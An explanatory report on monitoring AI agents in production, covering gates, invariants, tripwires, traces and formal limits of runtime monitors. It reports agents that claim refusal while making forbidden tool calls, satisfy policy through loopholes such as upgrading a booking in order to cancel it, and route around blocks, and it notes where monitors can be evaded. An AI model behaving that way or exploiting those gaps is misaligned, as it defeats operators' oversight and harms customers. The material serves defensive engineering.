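# Safety invariants, tripwires and replayable traces for monitoring AI agents in production

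## How a production agent acts, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it stops or is stopped. An agent is in production when it does this on live systems, for real customers, and its changes persist. Monitoring an agent means watching what it does while it runs and limiting what it can do. Ordinary software does most of this monitoring, because the agent acts too fast for people to approve each action.

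In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or move money, made up 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. In their view, there is no mature way yet to monitor agents at that volume.

A hypothetical online shop runs a customer-service agent with two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds of up to $200. The agent makes 100,000 tool calls a day across all its conversations, a little more than one a second. If a person needed thirty seconds to check each call, the shop would need about a hundred people working eight-hour shifts every day to check them all. An error rate of one call in ten thousand would mean ten bad calls a day.

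### The loop

The model inside that agent has no direct access to the order database or the payment system. It can only produce output, which may include a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given values, such as a refund of $40 on a certain order. The model never runs anything itself, according to *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, builds the model's input, executes its tool calls and keeps its state.

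Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The refund agent would follow the same ones:

1. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The harness joins the message to the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. The result is the model's input, or prompt.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which answers with either a message for the customer or a tool call. Here it asks to look up the order.
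3. The harness executes the call.
4. The harness appends the result (what the customer bought, when, for how much) to the prompt.
5. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt. This time the model may propose a refund, and the harness executes that too.
6. When the model produces a message and no tool call, the turn ends and control goes back to the customer.

One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the closing message is only part of the agent's output. The main product is the changed files for a coding agent and the money moved for the refund agent. Bolin also writes that when a conversation approaches the model's context limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the whole conversation. So anyone who wants the full record of a long run has to store it outside the prompt.

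### Where software can step in

Everything that passes between the model and the outside world goes through the harness, which makes checks possible at four points in the loop.

| Point in the loop | What software can inspect | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | The request | Refuse it before the model runs |
| The model has proposed a tool call | The tool, the values, the current state of the order | Allow the call, block it, change it, or hold it for a person |
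| The tool has run | The result, and the ledger before and after | Withhold the result, raise an alert, reverse the refund if the payment system permits |
| The model has written its closing message | The text | Withhold or edit the text; the refund has already gone out |

A gate works at the second of these points. It checks a proposed tool call and allows, blocks, changes or escalates it before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, users can attach their own programs, called hooks, to run at the start and end of a session, at each turn, and before and after a tool call. A hook that runs before a call can act as a gate. It receives the tool's name and values as structured data, and if it returns a denial, Claude Code does not run the call and shows the model the reason.

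Whether a check can stop an action depends on where it is attached and when it runs. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks in its agent toolkit run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. An agent in the middle gets neither, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the reference page for the JavaScript version of the toolkit, an input check starts at the same time as the model by default, so the agent may already have run tools by the time the check fails.

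### Why reading the text is not enough

Chatbots do harm through words, so developers trained and tested models to refuse in words. However, a model that refuses in words often still carries out the action.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with mock tools from six regulated fields and requests for forbidden data, most of them worded to get around the model's training. It then compared each model's closing message with the calls the model had made. Even when the instructions told the models to verify authorisation before every call, they refused in the closing message but had attempted a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in about 7% of the runs it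 refused. Some models may have looked up the data before deciding to refuse, which the study cannot always rule out. This makes little difference to the data's owner, since the request had already gone to the tool.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, isolated the effect more cleanly. They gave five open-weight models matched versions of each harmful request, once in plain chat and once with tools available, and counted only the requests that the model had refused in chat. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of those requests led to an unsafe tool call. The lowest rate was partly due to inactivity, since that model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. These models are fairly small, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

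Both experiments used requests that a model ought to refuse. Most of the shop's customers are honest, and failures on their requests are harder to notice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline help desk whose tools accept any well-formed request, including ones that the airline's written policy forbids. The agent was built on the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini. In 78% of the tasks it failed, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. An operator would have seen a transcript with no errors and a confirmation that the request had been completed.

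When Reddy and colleagues ran the much stronger GPT-5.2 through the same desk, their gates blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, so the cheaper model's weakness (it completed only 29.6% of the tasks) may not fully explain the blocked calls. Some of the GPT-5.2 blocks were probably mistakes, since one of the four gates had been right only 5% of the time with the cheaper model. Reddy and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

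Adding a second model that reads the text is not enough by itself. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents its own checking tool, argues that a text classifier such as Llama Guard will judge a command that erases a disk by the words around it, even though the important fact is that nobody can undo the command. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it seems sound.

### When every step passes and the run is wrong

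Checking each call before it runs prevents much of this problem, but not all of it. Suppose a customer paid $200 for an order. The agent refunds $150, then refunds another $150 an hour later in a new conversation. Each refund is under the limit, but together they total $300 on a $200 order.

*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, is built around steps that look reasonable individually but together lead to destruction or unauthorised access. Cartagena and Teixeira, whose own checks examine one call at a time, cite an attack study by Li and colleagues in which attacks that combined harmless-looking calls into harmful sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time. The fault in such runs lies in the connection between steps. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), lists several kinds of connection that a check on the current call or the final answer may miss: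 untrusted content shapes the values in a call, private information flows into public output, or an outdated memory triggers a privileged action.

Sometimes only the order of events is wrong. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a call that is acceptable after the user has logged in breaks the rules if the login never happened. Other runs go wrong without any forbidden action. A practitioner's account published in August 2026 by the CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes agents that seldom crash but instead call the same tool repeatedly or produce plausible output that is subtly wrong.

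### Five rules for the refund agent

The shop can write down most of what it cares about in five rules:

1. No single refund exceeds $200.
2. The harness has verified the customer's identity before any refund goes out.
3. The refunds on an order, added together, never exceed the sum the customer paid for it.
4. A refund changes the ledger by exactly the refunded amount.
5. The agent issues no more than a fixed number of refunds per hour, over all its conversations.

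The five rules look similar, but checking them requires different information. Software can check the amount limit from the tool call alone. The identity rule requires the conversation history, and the rule on order totals requires the order's record, including any refunds made in other conversations. The ledger rule can be checked only after the refund has run. The hourly cap requires a count across conversations. None of the five requires the model's own account of why it acted.

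### The five parts of the machinery

An invariant is a condition that must hold at every point of every run, whatever the agent decides. All five of the shop's rules are invariants. To enforce one, engineers usually turn it into a precondition, which must be true before a tool call runs, or a postcondition, which must be true afterward. They can write both as a formal contract on the tool.

A tripwire is a condition that gives evidence something is wrong and triggers an alert or a response. Examples include refunds at three times the usual rate for a Tuesday morning, or twenty identical lookups in a row. Alert thresholds set how far from normal the behavior must be to trigger a tripwire.

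A trace records, in order, a run's model inputs and outputs, tool calls and their results, checks, and decisions. The CNCF account adds timing and cost to each entry. With a good trace, an engineer can replay a run, which means executing it again wholly or partly from the recorded values.

Service-level measures come from the engineering of large websites. A service-level indicator is a measured ratio or delay, and a service-level objective is the target for it over a stated period. The shop might measure the share of refunds that pass through a working gate and aim for 99.9% over thirty days. This measures the oversight, not the agent's ability.

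Throttling means reducing an agent's speed, permissions or autonomy, up to a full stop. The shop could cut the refund limit to $50, require a person to approve each refund, or restrict the agent to lookups. Some of this is worth automating because agents act quickly. The CNCF account puts hard limits first and alerts second because an agent caught in a tight loop can use up its budget in seconds, before any alert goes out.

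### A broken rule and a warning sign

Invariants and tripwires are both conditions that software tests, but they differ in what a failed test means. Breaking an invariant is itself wrong, unless someone wrote the rule badly. For example, a shop should never refund a customer more than they paid. A tripwire only gives evidence of a possible problem. If refunds rise to three times their usual level, the cause may be fraud or a looping agent, but it may also be a shipment damaged in transit. A gate can therefore refuse a refund that would break an invariant without asking anyone, while someone should investigate when a tripwire fires, perhaps with a temporary limit on refunds in the meantime.

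The shop needs both constraints and monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen argue against relying on constraints alone because constraints assume that somebody predicted the failure, so monitoring is needed for the rest.

The word "tripwire" has an older use in AI safety. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) took up a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and defined tripwires as systems that watch a running artificial general intelligence and shut it down at signs of malfunction or danger. An artificial general intelligence is a still hypothetical machine with human-level ability at most mental tasks. They distinguished semantic tripwires, which refer to the contents of the machine's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers, from technical tripwires, which refer only to how the program executes, such as a sign that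 it has modified itself.

They likened the semantic kind to an assert statement, a line of code that halts the program if a stated condition is false, except that the watched program should not be able to read it. Strictly, an assert statement expresses an invariant, so tripwires and invariants were confused from early on, and they still are. In OpenAI's toolkit, any failed guardrail can trigger a "tripwire" that halts the run, and the worked example is a check for requests to do maths homework.

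In 2017, Babcock and colleagues worried that developers would ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to give false positives, and the concern still applies. At 100,000 calls a day, a tripwire that fires wrongly on one call in a thousand gives the shop 100 false alarms daily.

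## Writing invariants that software can enforce

The shop's five rules are still written in English. A gate can enforce a rule only if it is written as a condition with a definite yes or no answer, and checking that condition requires an exact record of what the agent has done.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, define such a record for Soteria, their experimental system for keeping tool-using agents within a written policy. They describe a run as a sequence of triples:

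σ = (a₁, x₁, r₁), (a₂, x₂, r₂), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)

In each triple, a is the tool the agent called, x the arguments it passed, and r the result. If the refund agent looks up an order and refunds $40 on it, the run has two triples. The triples record far less than a full trace because they leave out the model's inputs and text.

### Contracts and conformant runs

Each tool a has a contract (Pₐ, Qₐ). The precondition Pₐ constrains the arguments, and the postcondition Qₐ constrains the arguments and the result together. For the refund tool, Pₐ might require a positive amount of at most $200, and Qₐ might require a confirmation number from the payment system.

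A contract covers one call and ignores the rest of the run. Rules that connect several calls are logical formulas over the whole run, and Φ stands for the set of them. In He and colleagues' definition, a run is conformant if it meets two conditions:

- Every formula φ in Φ is true of the run, which logicians write as σ ⊨ φ.
- The arguments of every call satisfied that tool's precondition.

The formal definition omits the postcondition. Soteria still checks it after each call and aborts the run if the check fails, because a failure means the contract described the tool wrongly. Conformance also doesn't show whether the agent helped the customer. An agent that never calls a tool breaks none of the shop's rules, so He and colleagues score task completion separately.

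### The five rules as formulas

The shop's rules fall into four kinds. In the table, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", Σ means a sum, and # means a count. The sign ≺ means "came earlier than", and ≼ also includes the call itself.

| Kind | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Per-call | Refund limit | ∀ c: Refund. 0 < c.amount ≤ 200 |
| Ordering | Identity first | ∀ c: Refund. ∃ v: Verify. v ≺ c ∧ v.customer = owner(c.order) ∧ v.result = true |
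| Cumulative | Order total | ∀ c: Refund. Σ{d.amount : d is a Refund, d ≼ c, d.order = c.order} ≤ paid(c.order) |
| Cumulative | Hourly cap | ∀ c: Refund. #{d : d is a Refund, d ≼ c, c.time − d.time < 1 hour} ≤ N |
| State | Ledger | ∀ c: Refund. refunded_after(c.order) − refunded_before(c.order) = c.amount |

Writing the rules as formulas exposes details that the English left unspecified. "No single refund exceeds $200" allows a refund of minus $500, which some payment systems might treat as a charge. The harness verifies identity and the agent has no tool for it, so the harness has to record each verification in the run as if it were a tool call. The hourly cap requires a timestamp on each call, and the ledger rule requires a reading of the ledger before and after.

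Soteria's formulas can also check where a value came from. One of its airline rules requires a refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. A similar rule would stop the shop's agent from refunding an amount the customer made up. It would not catch an agent that looked up the right price and doubled it, because the doubled amount still depends on the lookup.

### Safety and liveness

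All five rules are safety properties. The term comes from the theory of programs and means that some specified bad thing never happens, whether or not it would hurt anyone. If a run breaks a safety property, some finite prefix (the run up to a certain step) already breaks it, and no later step can repair it. For example, once the agent has refunded $300 on a $200 order, the run has permanently broken the order-total rule.

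A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who is owed a refund gets one. No single moment in a run can break this rule, because the agent could always issue the refund later.

A monitor has access only to past events, but these are enough to check most safety properties. Soteria's monitor adds the proposed call to the history with the result left blank, and tests whether any formula would then be false. If so, it blocks the call and gives the model the reason. In an airline example, the model tries to cancel a reservation without checking whether the passenger has already flown. The monitor blocks the call and names the missing check, the model runs it, and the second attempt goes through.

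The ledger rule is harder to enforce. A finite prefix of the trace is enough to detect a violation, but that prefix includes the result of the refund. By then the money has moved, so the monitor can only stop the next call.

A common way to handle a liveness property is to add a deadline. "Every refund owed goes out within three days" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected at the end of the third day. However, stopping the agent then does not pay the customer, so the deadline works better as a trigger for an alert. The end of a task is also a natural deadline. Soteria checks at that point for unmet obligations, such as a requirement that the agent read back every file it writes.

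### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

Schneider's argument has three steps. The monitor observes only one execution, so the policy has to judge each execution by itself. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor cannot let an execution that is unacceptable so far continue just because later steps might correct it. And if the monitor rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so such monitors can enforce only safety properties. Schneider adds that they cannot enforce all of them. For example, they cannot enforce the three-day deadline because they cannot stop time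 from passing.

Some reasonable policies fail at the first step because no single run can show a breach. For example, the shop might want a guarantee that the agent's replies to one customer never depend on another customer's data. Checking this requires knowing whether a reply would have been different if the data had been different. A monitor can enforce only a stricter rule that implies the guarantee, such as no messages to a customer after the agent has opened anyone else's record, and this also blocks harmless messages. Schneider points out that the strictest rule, which forbids every execution, would satisfy any safety policy.

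It also follows that monitors can be combined. If the shop puts five gates in a row, one for each rule, the gates together enforce all five.

### Monitors that edit

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked what a monitor gains if it can change a program's stream of actions as well as halt it. Their truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do all of these.

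They require such a monitor to be sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, since a monitor that lets nothing out is sound for any policy they consider.

A monitor that can edit an agent's actions can enforce some rules that a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot. For example, if a confirmation email must follow every refund, an edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent proposes the email, then release both.

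This works poorly for a tool-using agent, because the model waits for each result before it chooses the next call. If the harness held the refund back, it would have to return a placeholder, which could change what the model does next. For programs that need a value back before they continue, Ligatti and colleagues usually recommend a stricter standard that requires a monitor to let each valid action through before it considers the next one.

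They also list cases in which the theory gives no protection. The monitor may be unable to observe an action, for example when the program has a direct route to a device. It may lack a fact that the policy depends on. The program may also corrupt the monitor's own code or data, which matters for any coding agent that can write to the files where its harness keeps the rules.

### A theory for irreversible tool calls

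Agents break several assumptions of the older theory. Their actions often cannot be undone, the arguments to those actions can take unlimited values, and some rules use terms that only a fallible judge can apply. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) rebuilds the theory for gates that decide before each irreversible call, and addresses these difficulties in separate results.

The main theorem is that a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can track which runs are still acceptable. The theorem assumes that the answers to any judgment questions are correct and fixed in advance. The gate's memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of data slots, and counters, including separate counters for each key, such as one for each recipient on each day.

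One direction of the proof shows how to enforce the policy, by keeping track of the run and refusing any call that would make it unacceptable. The other direction shows why the policy has to be a safety property. If it were not, there would be a forbidden run in which every prefix could still be extended to an acceptable run. A transparent gate has to allow each step of that run, because the run could still become acceptable, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

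This means the gate cannot enforce the confirmation rule. It cannot take back a refund that has gone out, and if it blocks the refund, it also blocks agents that were about to send the email. Letting the gate substitute one call for another does not help. The shop can get most of what it wants by requiring the confirmation to be in the mail queue before the refund goes out, which is an ordinary ordering rule.

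Ray also shows that checking the rules themselves can be impossible. If the rule language has two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, no program can tell, for every set of rules, whether the rules would ever forbid anything. The proof shows that such a program could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computation will ever finish.

The analysis becomes possible again if counters only go up, each counter belongs to one key, and rules compare counters only with fixed numbers. The $200 limit meets these restrictions. The hourly cap does too if the shop counts by clock hour, although the agent could then use a full allowance at 10:59 and another at 11:00. The order-total limit does not, because the amount paid varies from order to order. The gate can still enforce that limit, but Ray's result does not guarantee that a tool could analyze it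 in advance.

The theory's weakest point is its assumption that the judgments are correct. Ray had 23 judge models score 132 instructions, 35 of them attackers' goals, from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. When Ray set thresholds meant to guarantee that at most 5% of violations got through, every judge blocked everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because each threshold rested on only 17 or 18 violations, too few to certify a 5% limit for any judge. The results for a 10% limit are more informative: the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions.

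Ray also ran an agent with and without a small model as its gate, 949 times each. The gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. Ray takes this as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, an effect that a test on recorded runs would not show.

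### Soteria in tests

Rules written as formulas did better in Soteria's tests, though Soteria does more than block calls. Before the agent acts, a model writes a plan, and a program verifier checks it against the formulas. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan gives the agent another way to proceed.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from simulated airline and retail help desks and a benchmark of longer office and file work. With Soteria, no run broke a formula, while the best result for any alternative was 93% of runs without a violation. Soteria's perfect score is nearly guaranteed because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the test counts, so the completion figures are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52% of the airline tasks without a violation when nothing checked its calls, and 88% with Soteria. The cost per task rose from about 32 cents to 80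 cents.

The advantage was smaller in some settings. In five repeated runs of the airline test with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts at planning, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, an earlier monitor without a plan, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error. On the office and file tasks, no model with Soteria completed more than 19%.

Blocking unsafe actions can fail if the agent has no route to recovery. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The result comes from one study, and the survey gives its lowest grade of certainty to seven of the field's nine main claims.

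### How rules go wrong

A gate enforces the formula, which may differ from what the shop meant. A common cause is missing state. For example, a gate that sees only one conversation at a time passes both $150 refunds on a $200 order if they are requested in separate conversations. If a refund call times out, the run does not show whether the money went out, so it is safer to count the refund as paid until the ledger shows otherwise. Ordering rules can also allow more than the shop meant. The identity formula requires only that a verification happened earlier, so a check from last month would satisfy it unless the shop adds a time limit.

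Software can't check a rule like "block suspicious refunds" because "suspicious" is too vague to compute. The shop can define the word, for example as more than three refunds to one card in a month, though the definition will catch some honest customers and miss some fraud. Or it can have a model judge each refund, which makes the rule only as reliable as the model's judgment. Either option is better than leaving "suspicious" in the agent's instructions and treating that as a rule.

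Many teams will have a model translate their policy into formulas. On one benchmark cited by Dantas et al., only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations kept the original meaning. Those translations were into a language for planning problems, so the rate may be better for short rules about refunds. A wrong formula can still be well formed, and the gate will then enforce it without any error. He et al. also drafted their formulas with a model, then went through the policy clause by clause and corrected them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. When they later audited the results, they still found wrong and missing formulas.

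Agents also satisfy rules in ways that nobody intended. The airline's policy allows some cancellations only for business-class bookings. In one run without a monitor, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then canceled it. The benchmark gave the run a full score because the reservation ended up canceled. Soteria's formula takes the cabin class from an earlier lookup, so on its own it would allow the cancellation if the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade.

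Finally, sensible rules can conflict. When a shipment arrives damaged, the shop may owe hundreds of customers refunds within three days while the hourly cap blocks most of them. The gate will enforce the cap and let the deadline pass. Because an action must pass every gate, a new rule can only narrow the agent's options, and some combinations leave it with no permitted action. Soteria's verifier checks each plan for such dead ends before the agent starts. The shop could also decide in advance which rules a person may relax.

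### What developers enforce today

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how 40 popular open-source agent systems constrain the model at 496 call sites, the places in the code where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. The paper's contracts therefore surround model calls, whereas Soteria's surround tool calls.

Of the 5,017 constraints found, the program itself enforced about 78%, and the rest were only requests to the model. Among the constraints stated in prompts, 67% were requests that no code verified, including 268 that code could easily have checked, such as the maximum length of a list.

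Most of the checks that did exist were there to keep the program running. After a reply arrived, the most common ones extracted and cleaned up the usable part (557) or handled errors and retried (479). Only 114 checked that a value was on an allowed list or within a range. For the refund agent, extraction code would make sure that the reply contained a readable amount, and a range check would make sure that the amount was at most $200.

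Weng and colleagues then compared these constraints with what each call site needed. One AI agent read the code and described each site's job. A second agent, running on the same model but without access to the code, derived the necessary constraints from that description. Human reviewers checked the results. Of the 2,699 constraints derived, 63% were unmet or only partly met. Although 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met all of their constraints. Other analysts might derive somewhat different constraints, but that alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

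Weng and colleagues judged 17% of the gaps exploitable, but in many of those the missing constraint was unrelated to the possible attack. The rest represented 60 distinct weaknesses, 38 of which produced the bad behavior in tests. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and closed 23 of the weaknesses completely.

The strongest enforcement in their scheme removes the capability, so that no output from the model can break the rule. Only a quarter of the constraints that called for this kind of enforcement had it. The shop could enforce its first rule this way by using a payment account that cannot send more than $200 at a time, and the limit would then hold even if the gate failed.

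## Checks before an action runs

A payment account that cannot send more than $200 enforces the shop's first rule without any gate. The identity rule, the order total and the hourly cap depend on facts the payment system may not have, so software has to look up those facts before the refund is issued.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer who paid $200 for an order, and who has already received $150 back, asks for another $150 in a new conversation. The model proposes the refund, and the gate handles the call in six steps:

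1. The gate intercepts the call. The harness sends the proposal to the gate instead of the payment system, so no money can move yet.
2. It parses the arguments. The refund tool exists, the order number has the right form, and the amount is a number. The gate refuses any call that it cannot parse.
3. It fetches trusted state. The order record gives the owner, the $200 paid and the $150 already refunded. The harness's login record shows that the owner passed the identity check ten minutes ago. A counter shared by all conversations shows 31 refunds in the past hour, against a cap of 60.
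4. It evaluates the rules. The amount is under the limit, the identity check holds, and a 32nd refund is within the cap. However, $150 and $150 make $300, which is more than the customer paid.
5. It blocks the call.
6. It returns a reason: refunds on this order would exceed the $200 paid, and $50 is still refundable.

The model receives this reason instead of the tool's result and chooses its next action. It can offer the customer the remaining $50 or hand the conversation to a person.

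If every rule had passed, the gate would have allowed the call. It could also have rewritten the call to reduce the refund to $50. This is riskier than it looks, because the model's message to the customer may still give the amount as $150 unless the call's result includes the new amount. The gate can also escalate by holding the call until a person decides. This suits cases the rules cannot settle, such as an order with an incomplete record.

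Reddy and colleagues, whose airline gates came up earlier, use a simpler version with two outcomes:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

Each gate is a short function that reads the database, changes nothing and calls no model. The harness runs the gates in order and stops at the first rejection. Reddy and colleagues point out that the reason given for a rejection may help the agent independently of the block, but they did not test a gate that rejects actions without giving a reason.

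### What a gate depends on

A gate can check only the calls that pass through it. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement to check every access, and *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) lists it among the older principles behind gates for agents. If the refund agent also had a general tool for running programs, it might reach the payment system without calling the refund tool. The shop can prevent this by giving the payment credentials only to the gate, so that a call by any other route has no authority to move money.

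The agent must also be unable to change the gate's rules, code or counters, so the gate should run as a separate process under an account that the agent's tools cannot use.

The third condition is that the facts the gate read are still true when the call runs. Suppose two conversations about the same $200 order are open at once. In one, the gate reads that nothing has been refunded yet and allows a $150 refund. Before that refund reaches the ledger, the gate runs the same check for the other conversation, again finds no refunds, and allows another $150. Both checks were correct when they ran, but the shop has refunded $100 too much. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

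The guarantees of Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, don't cover this gap because they assume that no other process changes the tools' state. A shop with many conversations open at once cannot assume that. It can lock the order's record so that the check and the refund happen as one transaction. Or it can record the $150 as pending before it releases the call, and count pending refunds toward the total. Human approval makes the gap longer. If a person takes an hour to approve a held refund, the gate should check the rules again before releasing it.

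If the gate crashes, Reddy and colleagues let the call run, which is more acceptable in a benchmark than in a payment system.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules of this kind. In it, the shop could require a person's approval for refunds over $100:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check amount_over_100
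enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger, which activates the rule, can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is a list of predicates (functions that return true or false), and the rule applies only if all of them return true. The predicates therefore describe the violation, unlike a precondition, which describes what is permitted.

AgentSpec can respond to a broken rule in four ways: stop the run, ask a person, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan a different action. Stopping the run is harsher than the block in the refund example because it ends the whole task.

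Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. For a coding agent, they wrote rules against 750 risky instructions in 25 categories from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. The agent tried to run a program for 422 of the instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the agent had not written the fault that the instruction asked for. Excluding those categories, they flagged about 91% of the programs. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 harmless and let them run, so roughly one flag in six was unnecessary.

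Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, including 79% of those about breaking and dropping things. With rules it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system with rules obeyed the law in all eight scenarios, which were chosen because it had previously broken the law or become stuck in them. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so these results show that the rule language can express useful rules, but not how well such rules handle a hazard that nobody listed.

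The checks added almost no time to a run. Loading a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds and evaluating its predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a typical run lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

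### Agent-C: ordering rules, checked as the model writes

AgentSpec has no built-in way to say that one call must come before another. Agent-C has predicates for this. The most useful one for the shop is Before, which takes two tools, P and P′, and a condition on each:

Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) means ∀t. (toolₜ = P ∧ φ₁) ⇒ ∃t′ < t. (toolₜ′ = P′ ∧ φ₂)

The predicate Before requires that whenever the agent calls P and φ₁ is true, it has already called P′ in a way that makes φ₂ true. For the identity rule, P is the refund, P′ is the identity check, and φ₂ requires that the verified customer owns the order. After requires a later call, such as closing a file that the agent has opened. Seq requires both calls to happen, in order. A run with no refunds satisfies Before but would break a Seq rule that required one.

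Rules can also refer to facts that never came up in the conversation. The tools' developers supply read-only functions that look up these facts, and Agent-C runs them just before each tool call. For example, one retail rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to a PayPal account that the customer preferred. With Agent-C running, the model refused and transferred the customer to a person.

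Agent-C can check a tool call while the model is generating it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can control its output token by token, where a token is a short piece of text. Agent-C uses this control to have the model write the tool's name and then one argument at a time, and it checks each argument's type. Once the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the state, adds the call to the record of the run, and turns the record and the rules into one logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then determines whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and has the model try again. If the attempts run out, it substitutes a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

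To delete and rewrite the failing part of a call while the model is still generating it, Agent-C needs the model's token probabilities. Commercial providers do not expose these, so with their models Agent-C waits for the whole call, checks it, and prompts the model again if the call fails. Prompting again worked less well in the developers' test of a small open model on retail tasks. It wasted 257 tokens per run, compared with about 18 for deleting and rewriting, and the agent completed 37% of tasks rather than 42%.

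The main test used τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays the customer of a simulated shop or airline and another plays the agent. It has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. For each setting, Agent-C's developers added 17 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec rules and with DynaGuard, a smaller model that reads the policy and judges each call. The table gives the results for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks. The first two columns of figures are for retail, and the last two average retail and airline.

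| Guard | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation | Time per task | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s | 67.7 GB |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s | 81.4 GB |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s | 67.7 GB |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s | 69.7 GB |

As with Soteria, the perfect score follows from the design, so the completion figures are better evidence. However, Agent-C's developers wrote the AgentSpec rules, and may not have achieved the best results AgentSpec can give. On airline tasks AgentSpec did slightly better, with 38.7% against Agent-C's 35.8%. Stronger models gained less from Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from completing 76.5% of retail tasks to 80.5%, and GPT-5 from 71.0% to 73.6%. On the forbidden retail requests, Sonnet 4.5 completed 29% of the harmful goals without a guard and none with one.

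### Coded rules or a model as judge

DynaGuard's results in the table illustrate the usual worry about model judges. It reduced violations, but the agent completed far fewer tasks than with no guard. DynaGuard also needed more time and memory because it runs a second model.

Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard, a system in which a model reads the whole dialogue before every call that changes data. It made the average simulated airline conversation take 74% longer and added 347 model calls over 250 conversations. Their coded gate took microseconds per decision and made no model calls.

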